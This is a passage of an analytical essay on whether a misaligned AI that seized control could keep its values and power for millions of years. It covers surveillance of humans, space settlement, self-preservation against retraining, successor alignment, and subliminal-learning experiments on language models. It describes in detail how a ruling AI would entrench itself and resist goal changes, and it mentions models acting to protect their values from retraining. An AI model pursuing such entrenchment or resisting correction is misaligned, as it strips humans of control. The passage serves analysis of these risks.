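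Copies of Stalin might also quarrel, because each would want to be in charge. An AI wouldn't need a cure for ageing, and if it cared about the state of the world rather than its own position in it, its copies wouldn't quarrel over who was in charge.

**Designed successors.** Whoever builds an AI can try to choose its values, which parents can't do with their children. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers chose their preferences, and thinks advanced technology would probably allow the same for biological children. He therefore doubts that people in a permanent dictatorship would secretly hate the regime, as they do in novels. They would support it because someone had designed them to, and a ruler who knew this wouldn't need to spy on them.

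Values could become permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designed its children to agree with it could stop that progress without anyone intending to.

**Self-modification.** MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who can edit his own mind. The zealot might make himself unable to doubt. He might also give himself a preference that protects itself, such as a wish to obey his teacher and to go on having that wish. Digital minds could do this most easily, since their beliefs and preferences are stored in their code or in the numerical weights of a neural network. But the zealot needs to know which changes will have the effect he wants. An AI that didn't fully understand its own workings could damage its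 goals while trying to make them permanent.

**Technological maturity.** New technologies have often changed what people value. Farming brought people together in large settlements and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Once a civilisation has invented every major technology, this source of change will end.

An AI might not have to wait until technology stops advancing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that inventions change who is in charge mainly when rivals are fairly evenly matched. If one side already had almost everything, including as many loyal agents as it wanted, a new invention would probably not let a powerless group overtake it. MacAskill adds that better forecasting would help rulers avoid losing power through their own mistakes.

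**Concentrated power.** An AI that had taken over alone, like any single world power, would have no neighbours to bring about change. Some past regimes changed because of outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was defeated by other countries after 12 years. Japan had almost given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the government then rearmed. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier.

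The remaining threat to the ruler is rebellion. Coups and revolutions usually succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. If loyal AIs did all the work that kept the ruler in power, people couldn't bring it down by going on strike and would have to attack it. The Forethought report considers what it would take to assign each person an AI about as capable as a human to watch them all the time.

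In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost around $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. At that price, using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times what the world economy then produced. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. At the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $3 trillion a year after thirty years. Watching only the 40,000 people on the reserve would cost $3.5 billion a year even at 2022 prices, which an AI with factories all over Mercury could easily afford.

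A ruler that dominates the planet probably wouldn't need constant surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving to found a rival civilisation elsewhere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about computer security. If one system ran everything, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that wouldn't be possible if power were more spread out.

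**Space settlement.** If several AIs shared power after a takeover, none of them would be safe from the others on Earth. In space, each could keep its share if defence is much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks the balance of power could then stay roughly as it was when the settlers arrived, apart from trades and gifts.

The AI could start settling other star systems soon after the takeover. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each probe could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base and a radio telescope for receiving further instructions from home.

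History offers little evidence that a defence can be permanent. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill's argument works only if defenders have the advantage up to and at technological maturity, after which there would be no new weapons to overturn it. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics make a star system easier to defend than to attack.

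Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should be tougher. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humans worldwide mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills plants, but machines running on nuclear power don't need plants. They can't catch biological diseases, and error correction would make it very hard for a computer virus to arise and evolve by chance.

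The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. An AI could survive by moving to a few nearby solar systems that could exchange messages within a few years. If it spread to other galaxies, its branches would be too far apart to consult one another, but each could carry the same error-corrected values and the same rules for settling disagreements if they met.

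Aliens are the main exception to the argument, because they might be as powerful as the AI when it first met them. The Forethought report cites models suggesting that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, so the possibility gives little reason to expect change within the next few million years.

### Lock-in escape velocity

An AI that had just taken control would have few of these protections. It might rely on captured power stations and human technicians, and might only partly understand how its own goals worked. MacAskill argues that a ruler in this position could still become permanent if each period of security gave it time to prepare a longer one.

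MacAskill gives the example of a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. During those years they make it very likely that they will last another twenty, and during those twenty they do the same for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. People alive at that point could live indefinitely, even though nobody had yet invented a treatment that would keep them alive for ever.

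Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had described a similar gradual process, in which a ruler could spread the work over centuries, develop the technology along the way, and decide later which values to make permanent. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that a group might begin by securing only its own position and fix particular laws or values later, without ever having a grand plan. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the means to make anything permanent.

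MacAskill thinks most rulers would want to stay in power once they had it, because power helps them protect whatever they value. The same reasoning applies to an AI with almost any long-term goal. He also thinks it possible that the American Founding Fathers have already achieved something like a lock-in of their values. Their constitution has helped keep some of those values alive for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and uses it to enforce institutions based on those values, the values could last much longer.

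MacAskill says only that success at each step is very likely, but small differences in the odds matter a lot. After 17 steps, starting with the first ten years, the ruler would have lasted about 1.3 million years. If it had a 99% chance of getting through each step, it would complete all 17 about 84% of the time. At 90%, which many people would still call very likely, it would do so only about 17% of the time.

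| Time the ruler must last | Steps needed | Chance of success at 99% per step | Chance of success at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million years | 17 | 84% | 17% |
| A billion years | 27 | 76% | 6% |
| A trillion years | 37 | 69% | 2% |

Even the 90% column depends on a strong assumption, because each step is twice as long as the one before. To keep the same chance of getting through each step, the ruler has to halve its yearly risk of losing power from one step to the next. At 99% per step, that risk can be about one in a thousand during the first decade, but it has to fall to about one in 65 million by the seventeenth step, which lasts 655,360 years. A ruler whose risk stayed at one in a thousand per year would have practically no chance of lasting 20,000 years.

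If the chance of failure at each step never falls, the ruler must eventually fail. It can last indefinitely only if that chance keeps shrinking, and shrinks fast enough. For example, if the first step has a 10% chance of failure, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, the ruler has about an 81% chance of never failing. A high risk of failure early on therefore needn't prevent permanent rule, provided the ruler becomes safer with each step. The better copies, tests and defences described above are reasons to expect that it might.

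Multiplying the odds also wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. An AI that survives the first few is probably good at keeping its goals stable, which makes it more likely to survive the rest. Suppose we can't tell whether an AI has solved the problem of keeping its goals stable, so we think it equally likely that its chance of surviving each step is 99.9% or 50%. Its chance of surviving the first step is then about 75%. Multiplying 75% across 17 steps gives less than a 1% chance of ruling for a million years. But an AI with the 99.9% rate would survive all 17 steps about 98% of the time, and one with the 50% rate almost never would, so the true chance is about 49%.

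An AI that rules for thirty years and then breaks down, as in the recovery scenario, completes the first two steps but fails at the third. In the twenty-ninth year, an observer might have found it hard to distinguish from an AI that would rule for a million years.

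## Would a misaligned AI's values last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write in their Forethought report that they won't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Their argument assumes that somebody can align AI systems. A misaligned AI's makers failed to do that, so the AI would have to solve the problem itself to get other systems to carry on its work.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruler who only wants stability faces an easier version of this problem than today's developers do. AIs of roughly human ability are good enough to keep an institution running, so the ruler doesn't have to align anything much smarter. A ruler without rivals can also use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years studying how a single system works. The new AIs' values need only be close to the ruler's, because one slightly imperfect handover to them may change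 those values less than endless imperfect handovers between human generations would.

An AI that ruled alone would have the first two advantages as well. Unlike a human developer, it could also copy itself exactly, and a new copy would start with the same goals. But if value fragility applies to AIs as it may apply to people, an AI that pushed its goal to extremes could find the future built by a successor with slightly different values almost worthless.

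### The incentive to keep a goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect that goal from change. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and engineers offer to rewrite it so that it wants staples. It would refuse, because it would predict that after the rewrite it would make staples, leaving fewer paperclips in the world, which is a bad result by its current goal. The AI only needs to understand that its future behaviour depends on what it will want, and doesn't need to be attached to its goal.

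After a takeover, nobody could retrain the AI against its will, and it could spend centuries studying how it works. But it might want to keep its goals and still not know how, just as people sometimes change in ways they resolved not to. The argument that an AI would preserve its goals also applies best to one that cares how the world turns out over a long time, since a system that mainly wants to finish its current task has little reason to protect its future goals.

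Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An AI might gain by changing its goals if the change made a threat believable, since an AI that really wanted revenge would deter attackers better than one that was bluffing.

An AI with many goals might also change some of them on purpose. When two goals conflict, it may revise one to fit the other and regard this as correcting a mistake. A reader of the online essay *value drift threat models* suggests that in a deep neural network, only the most central goal is likely to resist such changes. Even that goal might not survive as the AI learns a lot and designs successors.

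If the reader is right, the people on the reserve may not stay safe. Greenblatt expects humans to survive partly because the AI may care about them slightly, but a slight concern is unlikely to be the AI's most central goal. The AI could keep its main aim for a million years but lose its small concern for people in the first century. It would then close the reserve, even though hardly anything would have changed by its own standards.

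### Learning and changing concepts

Learning could change an AI's goals unless the AI stored them separately from its knowledge. Today's neural networks store both in the same set of numbers, so training that changes one can change the other. An AI could freeze those numbers and record everything it learned in notes, but reading the notes might still change how it behaved.

A goal can also stop fitting an AI's understanding of the world as that understanding changes. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. Suppose training has left an AI wanting as many computer chips as possible, and centuries later it invents a computer made of a cloud of gas, with no separate parts. Its goal could now mean more computation or more pieces of silicon. Both interpretations fit everything it has done so far, because until now it couldn't have one without the other.

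It may be unclear whether an AI that chooses the gas clouds has changed its values or only learned something. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three reasons to suspect a change:

- The later AI wants something that plainly contradicts what the original stated.
- The original, given a fair summary of what the later AI wants, would be confident that it had broken a rule the original never wanted broken.
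- The later AI's conclusion depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The third is the most troubling for the chip maker. The AI could wake several old copies of itself and describe the gas clouds differently to each, and half of them might choose computation and half silicon. In that case, its original goal never settled which to choose, so there is no original answer to preserve. The AI could pick one reading and keep it forever, but its values would then depend partly on an accident that happened centuries after the takeover.

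### Would an AI build its own successor?

*Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the successor alignment problem as the one AIs need to solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned with them. An AI that could not solve it might prefer to have no successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because a better AI would threaten the original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people.

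He imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on. The first AI tries to switch it off, but the steel collector has learned to protect itself and destroys its maker.

Giving the successor the same goal might not help. Suppose the first AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it copies this rule word for word, the successor will get credit only for its own paperclips. The two will then compete for the same steel, and the successor will be better at getting it. Salib considers having both systems work to raise a single shared score, but then the first AI has to care about the score, and it may not. Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people want good food and sex and often use contraception. An AI that learned to make paperclips might likewise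 have come to want steel for its own sake, while a successor that learned from the same score might prefer aluminium. To pass on what it really wants, the first AI would have to find those wants in its own network, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Salib thinks an AI will probably learn to recognise this danger before it can solve it. He predicts that progress will stall for a while at about human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

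Critics reply that an AI could become much more capable without risking its goals. It could buy faster processors, build narrow tools, or run thousands of copies of itself and delete each one after a day's work. People take medicines and practise skills without worrying that their values will change. A defender of Salib's view can answer that safe improvements like these are less likely to transform what a system can do, and that even a large increase in speed might change its behaviour. This answer seems right for the most dramatic improvements, but an AI that had already taken over might not need them.

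Competition is a stronger reply. If 99 AIs refuse to build a successor and the hundredth builds one anyway, the hundredth may end up in charge. Human developers may also build better systems even if the existing ones object, and they already use their current models to help build them. Salib hopes AIs could cooperate to resist such pressure more easily than humans can.

Neither kind of pressure would affect an AI that ruled alone, because it would have no developers or rivals. It could wait a thousand years before changing anything important. Salib offers his argument as a reason to worry less about AI, but after a takeover the same caution would help make the AI's values permanent. It would also give the AI a reason to stop anyone else from building a better system. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention this possibility for a ruler that relies on less capable AIs because those AIs have more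 stable goals.

A careless AI might build a more powerful successor in its first week and lose control of it. The first AI's goals would then disappear along with it. But the successor would have as much reason to keep humans out of power as the first AI had, so very little might change for the people on the reserve.

### Several AIs with different goals

If several AIs took over together, the values that governed the world could change even if none of the AIs changed its own values. One AI might win a war against the others, or they might make a deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values could jointly design an AI that represents all their interests, then give it enough military power to enforce the agreement. The three writers had human groups in mind, but rival AIs could do the same. The result would be a mixture of values that none of them had wanted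 at the start, and it might be very stable.

Competition could also favour some values over others. Suppose one AI spends all its resources on growth, while another spends a tenth of its resources each year on sculptures. Eventually the first will own nearly everything. This effect mostly disappears if the second AI is patient, because it can grow as fast as possible for a million years and make its sculptures afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think values will have little tendency to outcompete one another if AIs can pursue power equally well whatever they ultimately want.

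Some critics believe that even a single AI couldn't prevent this kind of selection among its own parts. It would consist of a huge number of programs and machines, and it couldn't check all their effects on the world. Any part that happened to be copied more often would become more common, and eventually the whole system would serve its own spread instead of its original goal.

But even if such parts arose, the system might still be able to control them. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and for decades it usually suppresses those that multiply in ways that harm it. It does this without foresight, whereas a capable AI could anticipate the danger and design against it. However, cancer eventually kills many people, and decades are very short compared with the periods in question.

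### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson doubts that AI would freeze values for ever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, he says MacAskill mixes up two processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the second, nobody takes over, but long competition in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common.

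Hanson's main objection to the takeover version is that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but programmers keep changing it, and it tends to stop working well as it ages. One reader of *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* added that firms age too, as founders leave and success makes those who remain arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent.

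These examples show that a long life isn't enough to preserve values, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that is trying to stay the same. A firm has to keep up with other firms, and its people have their own aims and eventually retire or die. A program on a disk doesn't change by itself. It stops working because people replace the machines and other programs it depends on, and an AI in control of the world could decide whether to replace them.

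Hanson's objection is harder to answer for an AI that has to keep learning. He sees good reasons to doubt that AIs will keep their values in a separate module, and the design of current neural networks supports this view. Unchanged copies of the AI might catch changes in its values by checking its decisions, but nobody has tested this for anywhere near as long as it would need to work.

Hanson also argues that permanent values would require one power to dominate everyone else. He thinks the only one of MacAskill's scenarios that could come close is a single AI suddenly becoming far more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. That is a reason to doubt that a takeover will happen, or that one AI would carry it out alone, but it has little bearing on what would happen after a successful takeover.

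His last point is that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely accept this, though they estimate a somewhat longer wait. The AI could keep its part of space and its values if nobody could seize or destroy territory that others already held. Otherwise the outcome is very hard to predict. The danger would eventually pass, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. A single power that controlled such a cluster by then would never meet an outsider again.

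So Hanson is probably right that an AI couldn't count on ruling forever. But a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. And if aliens arrived, they would be much more likely to take the AI's place than to put people back in charge.

### What experiments on language models have found

Nobody can yet test whether an AI would keep its values for a million years, but researchers have tested whether a language model passes a trait to another model that learns from it. This is one way a successor might inherit values without anyone intending it.

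In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than before, although nothing in its training data mentioned them.

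Cloud and colleagues partly attributed this to the two models' common origin. If the teacher and student began with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to make its weights more like the teacher's in other ways. The effect mostly failed to appear when the teacher and student started from different models.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to a chain of models. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, to prefer owls and had it produce 30,000 number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed the filter. That student produced numbers for the next student, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three chains and asked every model, in 20 different ways, to choose an animal.

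The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did in 21.1%. The untouched model never mentioned owls in 300 tries. After the large drop in the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average. If it kept falling at that pace, it would reach about 0.1% after another 50 generations.

The decline might not continue like that. Vo and colleagues measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers', and this shift levelled off while the answers were still changing. When they removed the standard instructions that normally precede a question, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but the shift was still there on every question. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the untouched model made that model mention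 owls. An AI that checked only its successors' behaviour could therefore miss a trait that they still carried.

These figures come from favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because most of the teacher's answers passed the filter. In a separate chain, the teacher kept answering in words, so hardly any data reached the students and the preference died out.

**Different models.** An AI that built a better successor would probably change the design as well as the training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much teacher and student need to have in common, using small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did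 and, in those cases, the typical rise in its probability of naming that animal.

| Teacher and student | Share of students that beat every control | Typical rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
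| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

So a preference can pass between two models with different starting weights, sizes or architectures, but much more weakly than between models that share them. If a ruling AI's values spread in the same way, a near copy would pick up many of them by accident, while a redesigned successor would pick up very few.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is an artefact of one training method, called LoRA, which leaves a model's weights alone and adds a small set of adjustable numbers. The effect depends heavily on the size of this set, called its rank. Before training, their Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After learning from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. Without the standard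 opening instructions, the rank 32 figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

Tang and colleagues did find the effect in a Pythia model after training all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Their model was far smaller than the Qwen model, and each result may be correct for its own model.

A fondness for owls is also very different from a goal that an AI would take over the world to achieve. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these studies can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of owls, which would make it mention them more often. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students sometimes acquire a related trait alongside the teacher's trait or instead of it. For an AI trying to preserve its values, this might be worse than losing them, because it could more easily mistake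 a successor with a related goal for one that shares its values.

Vo, Tang and Nief and their colleagues start each student as a copy of a model that never had the trait. Their experiments therefore test whether a trait can spread, not whether a model that already has it would keep it through further training. In a related experiment that Vo and colleagues mention, Roe and colleagues also restarted from the original model in each round, but trained it on text that openly showed the trait. The seven traits they tested usually faded or held steady. In other tests, models have sometimes acted to protect their existing values from retraining.

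These experiments all concern accidental inheritance. A ruling AI that wanted to pass on its goals wouldn't limit its successors' training data to numbers. It would copy its weights, explain its aims and test the result, so the decay over ten generations is weak evidence that its values would fade. The experiments are better evidence that the maker of an AI can pass on traits without knowing it, and an AI that built its own successors might do the same.

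### Could the values change without humans regaining control?

Most of the ways a misaligned AI's values could change would still leave humans without power, so doubts about whether those values would last are little reassurance.

| What happens | The AI's original goals | Who rules afterwards | Do people regain power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or a new concept changes what the AI wants | Change | The same AI | Only if its new goals favour it |
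| The AI puts off improving itself | Last longer | The same AI, with slower progress | No |
| The AI builds a successor with other aims | Lost | The successor | Only if the successor wants it |
| Several AIs fight or make a deal | Survive in part, or not at all | The winner, or an AI they design together | Only if the deal includes it, or the war destroys them all |
| The AI breaks down | Lost | Nobody at first | Yes, if enough people are left |
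| Aliens arrive | Survive if the AI can defend itself | The AI or the aliens | Only if the aliens want it |

A change in values would restore human control only if the AI came to want to give up its power, and few goals would lead it to do that. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, discusses a scheme for tricking an AI into making itself good, and argues that turning completely alien goals into ones compatible with human flourishing might be about as hard as building an aligned AI from scratch. If so, an AI is very unlikely to drift into such goals.

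It might still get there if it drifted for long enough, but the drift will probably stop. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance were 1% per century, the society would have a 63% chance of entering one within 10,000 years and a more than 99% chance within 50,000. The values that last would be the ones the AI happened to have when it learned how to keep them, which might differ from those it had when it took over.

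Even if a misaligned AI's goals don't last, humans could have little chance of regaining control. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each time the AI's goals change, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it hands power back to humans and a one in ten chance that its new goals are permanent. Otherwise, its goals change again later. The first change ends the original goals, but the chance that humans ever regain control is only 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%. Even this 1% figure assumes that people survive every change, and any change could remove the AI's reason for keeping them alive.

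The forecaster in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition might therefore see humanity's loss of control become locked in long before the machines' behavior does. Soon after the takeover, she could be nearly certain that no human would ever again decide what happens to the asteroid belt, but it might be thousands of years before she could predict what the machines would do with it.

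## How does the answer change what is worth preventing?

Many people who want to help the distant future concentrate on preventing human extinction because they doubt they can predictably change how good a surviving civilisation will be. A good law may make no difference in ten thousand years, but extinction would be permanent.

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that people who have given up on influencing the quality of the long-run future lose their long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. The AI would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, so preventing the takeover changes which civilisation the future contains, but probably not whether it contains one. Calling the takeover bad for the long run is therefore a judgement about the quality of that future.

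MacAskill compares this with whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power this century. If we can judge that AI rule would be worse than human rule, he sees no strong reason why we couldn't also form a view about which country's dominance would be worse.

He isn't defending takeover. He suspects most readers think the AI's civilisation would be worse, and he wants them to notice that they are already trying to influence the quality of the future. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how valuable the future will be, and he expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

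### Can the sceptic still oppose takeover?

The sceptic could reply that two human-run futures resemble each other far more than either resembles an AI-run one. MacAskill answers that human-run futures which are equally easy to imagine probably vary dramatically in value too. Both claims could be true, and neither settles what we can predict. Someone might have good grounds for preferring people to a paperclip maximiser but no idea whether to prefer Washington or Beijing. That is reasonable, but a sceptic who takes this position accepts that we can sometimes predictably influence how good the future is, and so has to assess each proposal separately instead of dismissing them all.

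The sceptic could also deny that the AI's civilisation would contain anyone. In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, held a week-long debate on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), five guests debated the question in writing with the forum's readers. One guest, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single AI to take over without being conscious or valuing anything humans value. David Manheim, who joined the discussion, thought something similar was the most likely default. If they are right, a takeover would leave the universe as empty as human extinction from an asteroid strike would, and the sceptic can oppose both for the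 same reason.

MacAskill gave at least an 80% chance that there will be a lot of conscious AIs if AI takes over, which leaves up to a 20% chance of few or none. His estimates about replacement civilisations imply about a 25% chance that our part of the universe stays empty after an extinction that doesn't involve AI. On these figures, even a sceptic who cared only about whether anyone exists could think a takeover up to four fifths as bad as that kind of extinction. MacAskill's argument therefore weakens this sceptic's reason to prevent a takeover but doesn't remove it.

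The sceptic might also say that a takeover lasts, whereas ordinary reforms fade. In the symposium, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen made the related point that extinction is permanent, but the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions are far more likely to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

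A sceptic who relies on lock-in faces a problem. If the AI's values drift, its civilisation may be as hard to predict after a million years as ours would be, which would remove much of the long-term case against the takeover. If the AI can keep its values fixed, human rulers with obedient AI could probably fix theirs too, so who those rulers were would matter for the very long run.

### How likely is a replacement?

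Suppose an engineered pandemic kills every human but leaves most other mammals alive. MacAskill puts the chance that another species rebuilds civilization above 50%. If none does, he puts the chance that aliens come at around 50%. Taking both as 50%, the chance that nobody replaces us is 50% × 50%, or 25%.

Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours on average, MacAskill thinks preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than if there were no replacement. On these figures, our extinction would improve the long-run future only if a replacement civilisation were worth over a third more than ours.

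Mogensen is much less hopeful that another species would build a civilisation after us. Humans accumulate technology and pass it on through culture, and he finds it plausible that evolution rarely produces this ability. If so, a pandemic that killed all humans would probably leave Earth without a civilisation for good, and he suggests that such a pandemic might be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to die out.

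His doubt should also affect the estimate for aliens. If evolution has little tendency to produce technological species on Earth, the same may be true elsewhere, and fewer aliens would be coming.

| Chance that another species rebuilds | Chance that aliens come if none does | Chance that nobody replaces us |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% |

If the last row is right, taking replacement into account only slightly lowers the estimated value of preventing extinction.

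A replacement species would also lose resources by starting late, but not enough to make it worthless. Even if each year of delay lost a billionth of the reachable resources, which is more than Greenblatt estimated in his Redwood Research notes, a species that took 300 million years to appear would lose less than a third of them.

### Is extinction or takeover the greater loss?

Suppose a human-run future is worth 1, a replacement civilisation's future is worth *r*, and an AI-run future is worth *a*. If the chance of replacement is 75%, the expected value of the future is 0.75*r* after extinction without AI and *a* after a lasting takeover.

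A replacement adds nothing to *a*, because an AI that stays in control also prevents any replacement. The AI occupies the place that a pandemic would leave open to others, and it may be much worse than whoever would have come next.

| Value of a replacement civilisation (*r*) | What extinction without AI leaves | Takeover is the greater loss if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | *a* is below 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | *a* is below 0.375 |
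| 0.1 | 0.075 | *a* is below 0.075 |

If *r* is 1 and the AI's future is worth 0.1, a takeover loses 0.9 and extinction loses 0.25. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would then be worth as much as reducing extinction risk by 3.6 points. Elsewhere in his series, MacAskill treats both outcomes as worth roughly zero, which is simpler but hides this difference.

The value of *a* depends on whether the AI's civilisation would contain good lives. There is even less evidence about *r*. According to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, researchers have made some progress estimating how common intelligent life is, but have hardly begun to compare how much good different civilisations would do.

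Maxime Riché, a participant in Tremlett's symposium, argued from the mediocrity principle that, without evidence that humans are unusual, we should assume other civilisations would do about as well as we would, which makes *r* about 1. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would then be much the same as letting aliens take over. Riché said it wouldn't, because an alien civilisation we know nothing about may have succeeded in giving its AI good goals, whereas we already know that a misaligned AI comes from a failure to do so. So we can consistently expect *r* to be close to 1 and *a* to be much lower.

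MacAskill had some sympathy with the mediocrity principle but thought it fitted badly with the belief that people can make the future better or worse. If we can raise or lower the value of our civilisation, it is unclear which of its possible values we should assign to other civilisations. He preferred to ask whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a random civilisation.

A replacement civilisation might also lose control of its own AI. If it had a 20% chance of doing so, and the result were worth 0.1, then *r* would be 80% × 1 + 20% × 0.1, or 0.82. The expected value after extinction would then be about 0.62, still much more than the 0.1 after a takeover.

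These comparisons assume that the AI lasts. If it kills everyone and then breaks down, other mammals may evolve into a replacement. If it has already boiled the oceans, only aliens can replace us, and the expected value is about 0.5*r. So someone who thinks the AI's civilisation would be nearly worthless has a reason to prefer an AI that would break down because it can't maintain its own power stations. But weaker AIs may be the most likely to kill people during a takeover, so preferring one for the sake of the distant future might be worse for everyone alive now.

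### The 2025 debate

The participants had to say whether extra effort would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The organisers defined "our" as intelligent life from Earth, so if an AI killed every human but survived itself, that didn't count as extinction. Most work against AI takeover therefore counted as improving the future.

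One voter in the forum's *Discussion Thread* ignored the definition because they thought it completely changed the ordinary meaning of "extinction". Tremlett considered counting a world as extinct if it contained only AIs without consciousness or moral value. Another participant objected that people who disagree about what has moral value would then disagree about what counts as extinction.

MacAskill suggested replacing the two options with four tasks:

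- making sure that intelligent life from Earth has a future at all;
- making human-run futures better;
- making AI-run futures better;
- making human-run futures more likely.

Preventing takeover belongs to the last task. A pandemic shelter serves mainly the first.

| Participant | Estimate or central claim | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 1% to 5% chance this century of a point of no return for intelligent life from Earth | Improving the futures in which it survives |
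| Moorhouse | Well below 1% chance that intelligent life from Earth, including AI, dies out this century | Gave no ranking, but suspected that most work on existential risk doesn't target literal extinction |
| Mogensen | Extinction at least as likely as lock-in | Gave no ranking, but worried that efforts to improve values would wash out |
| Colbourn | About 90% chance this century that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere, without a moratorium | Stopping the development of the most advanced AI |
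| John | By default, we will achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value | Improving the future, though he spent more on preventing extinction |
| St Jules | Creating happy people doesn't benefit them | Improving the lives of whoever will exist |

Much of the large apparent disagreement between Moorhouse and Colbourn comes from what they count. Moorhouse counted a surviving AI as intelligent life and struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AIs. Colbourn doubted that such an AI would be alive or matter morally. They might still disagree about how likely a takeover is, but these two figures don't show it.

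Cotton-Barratt wrote in *Discussion Thread* (2025) that existential risk from AI almost entirely concerns the value of futures where "we" survive, even if all the humans die. He still thought this risk deserved the most attention. So someone can accept MacAskill's reclassification and remain just as worried about takeover.

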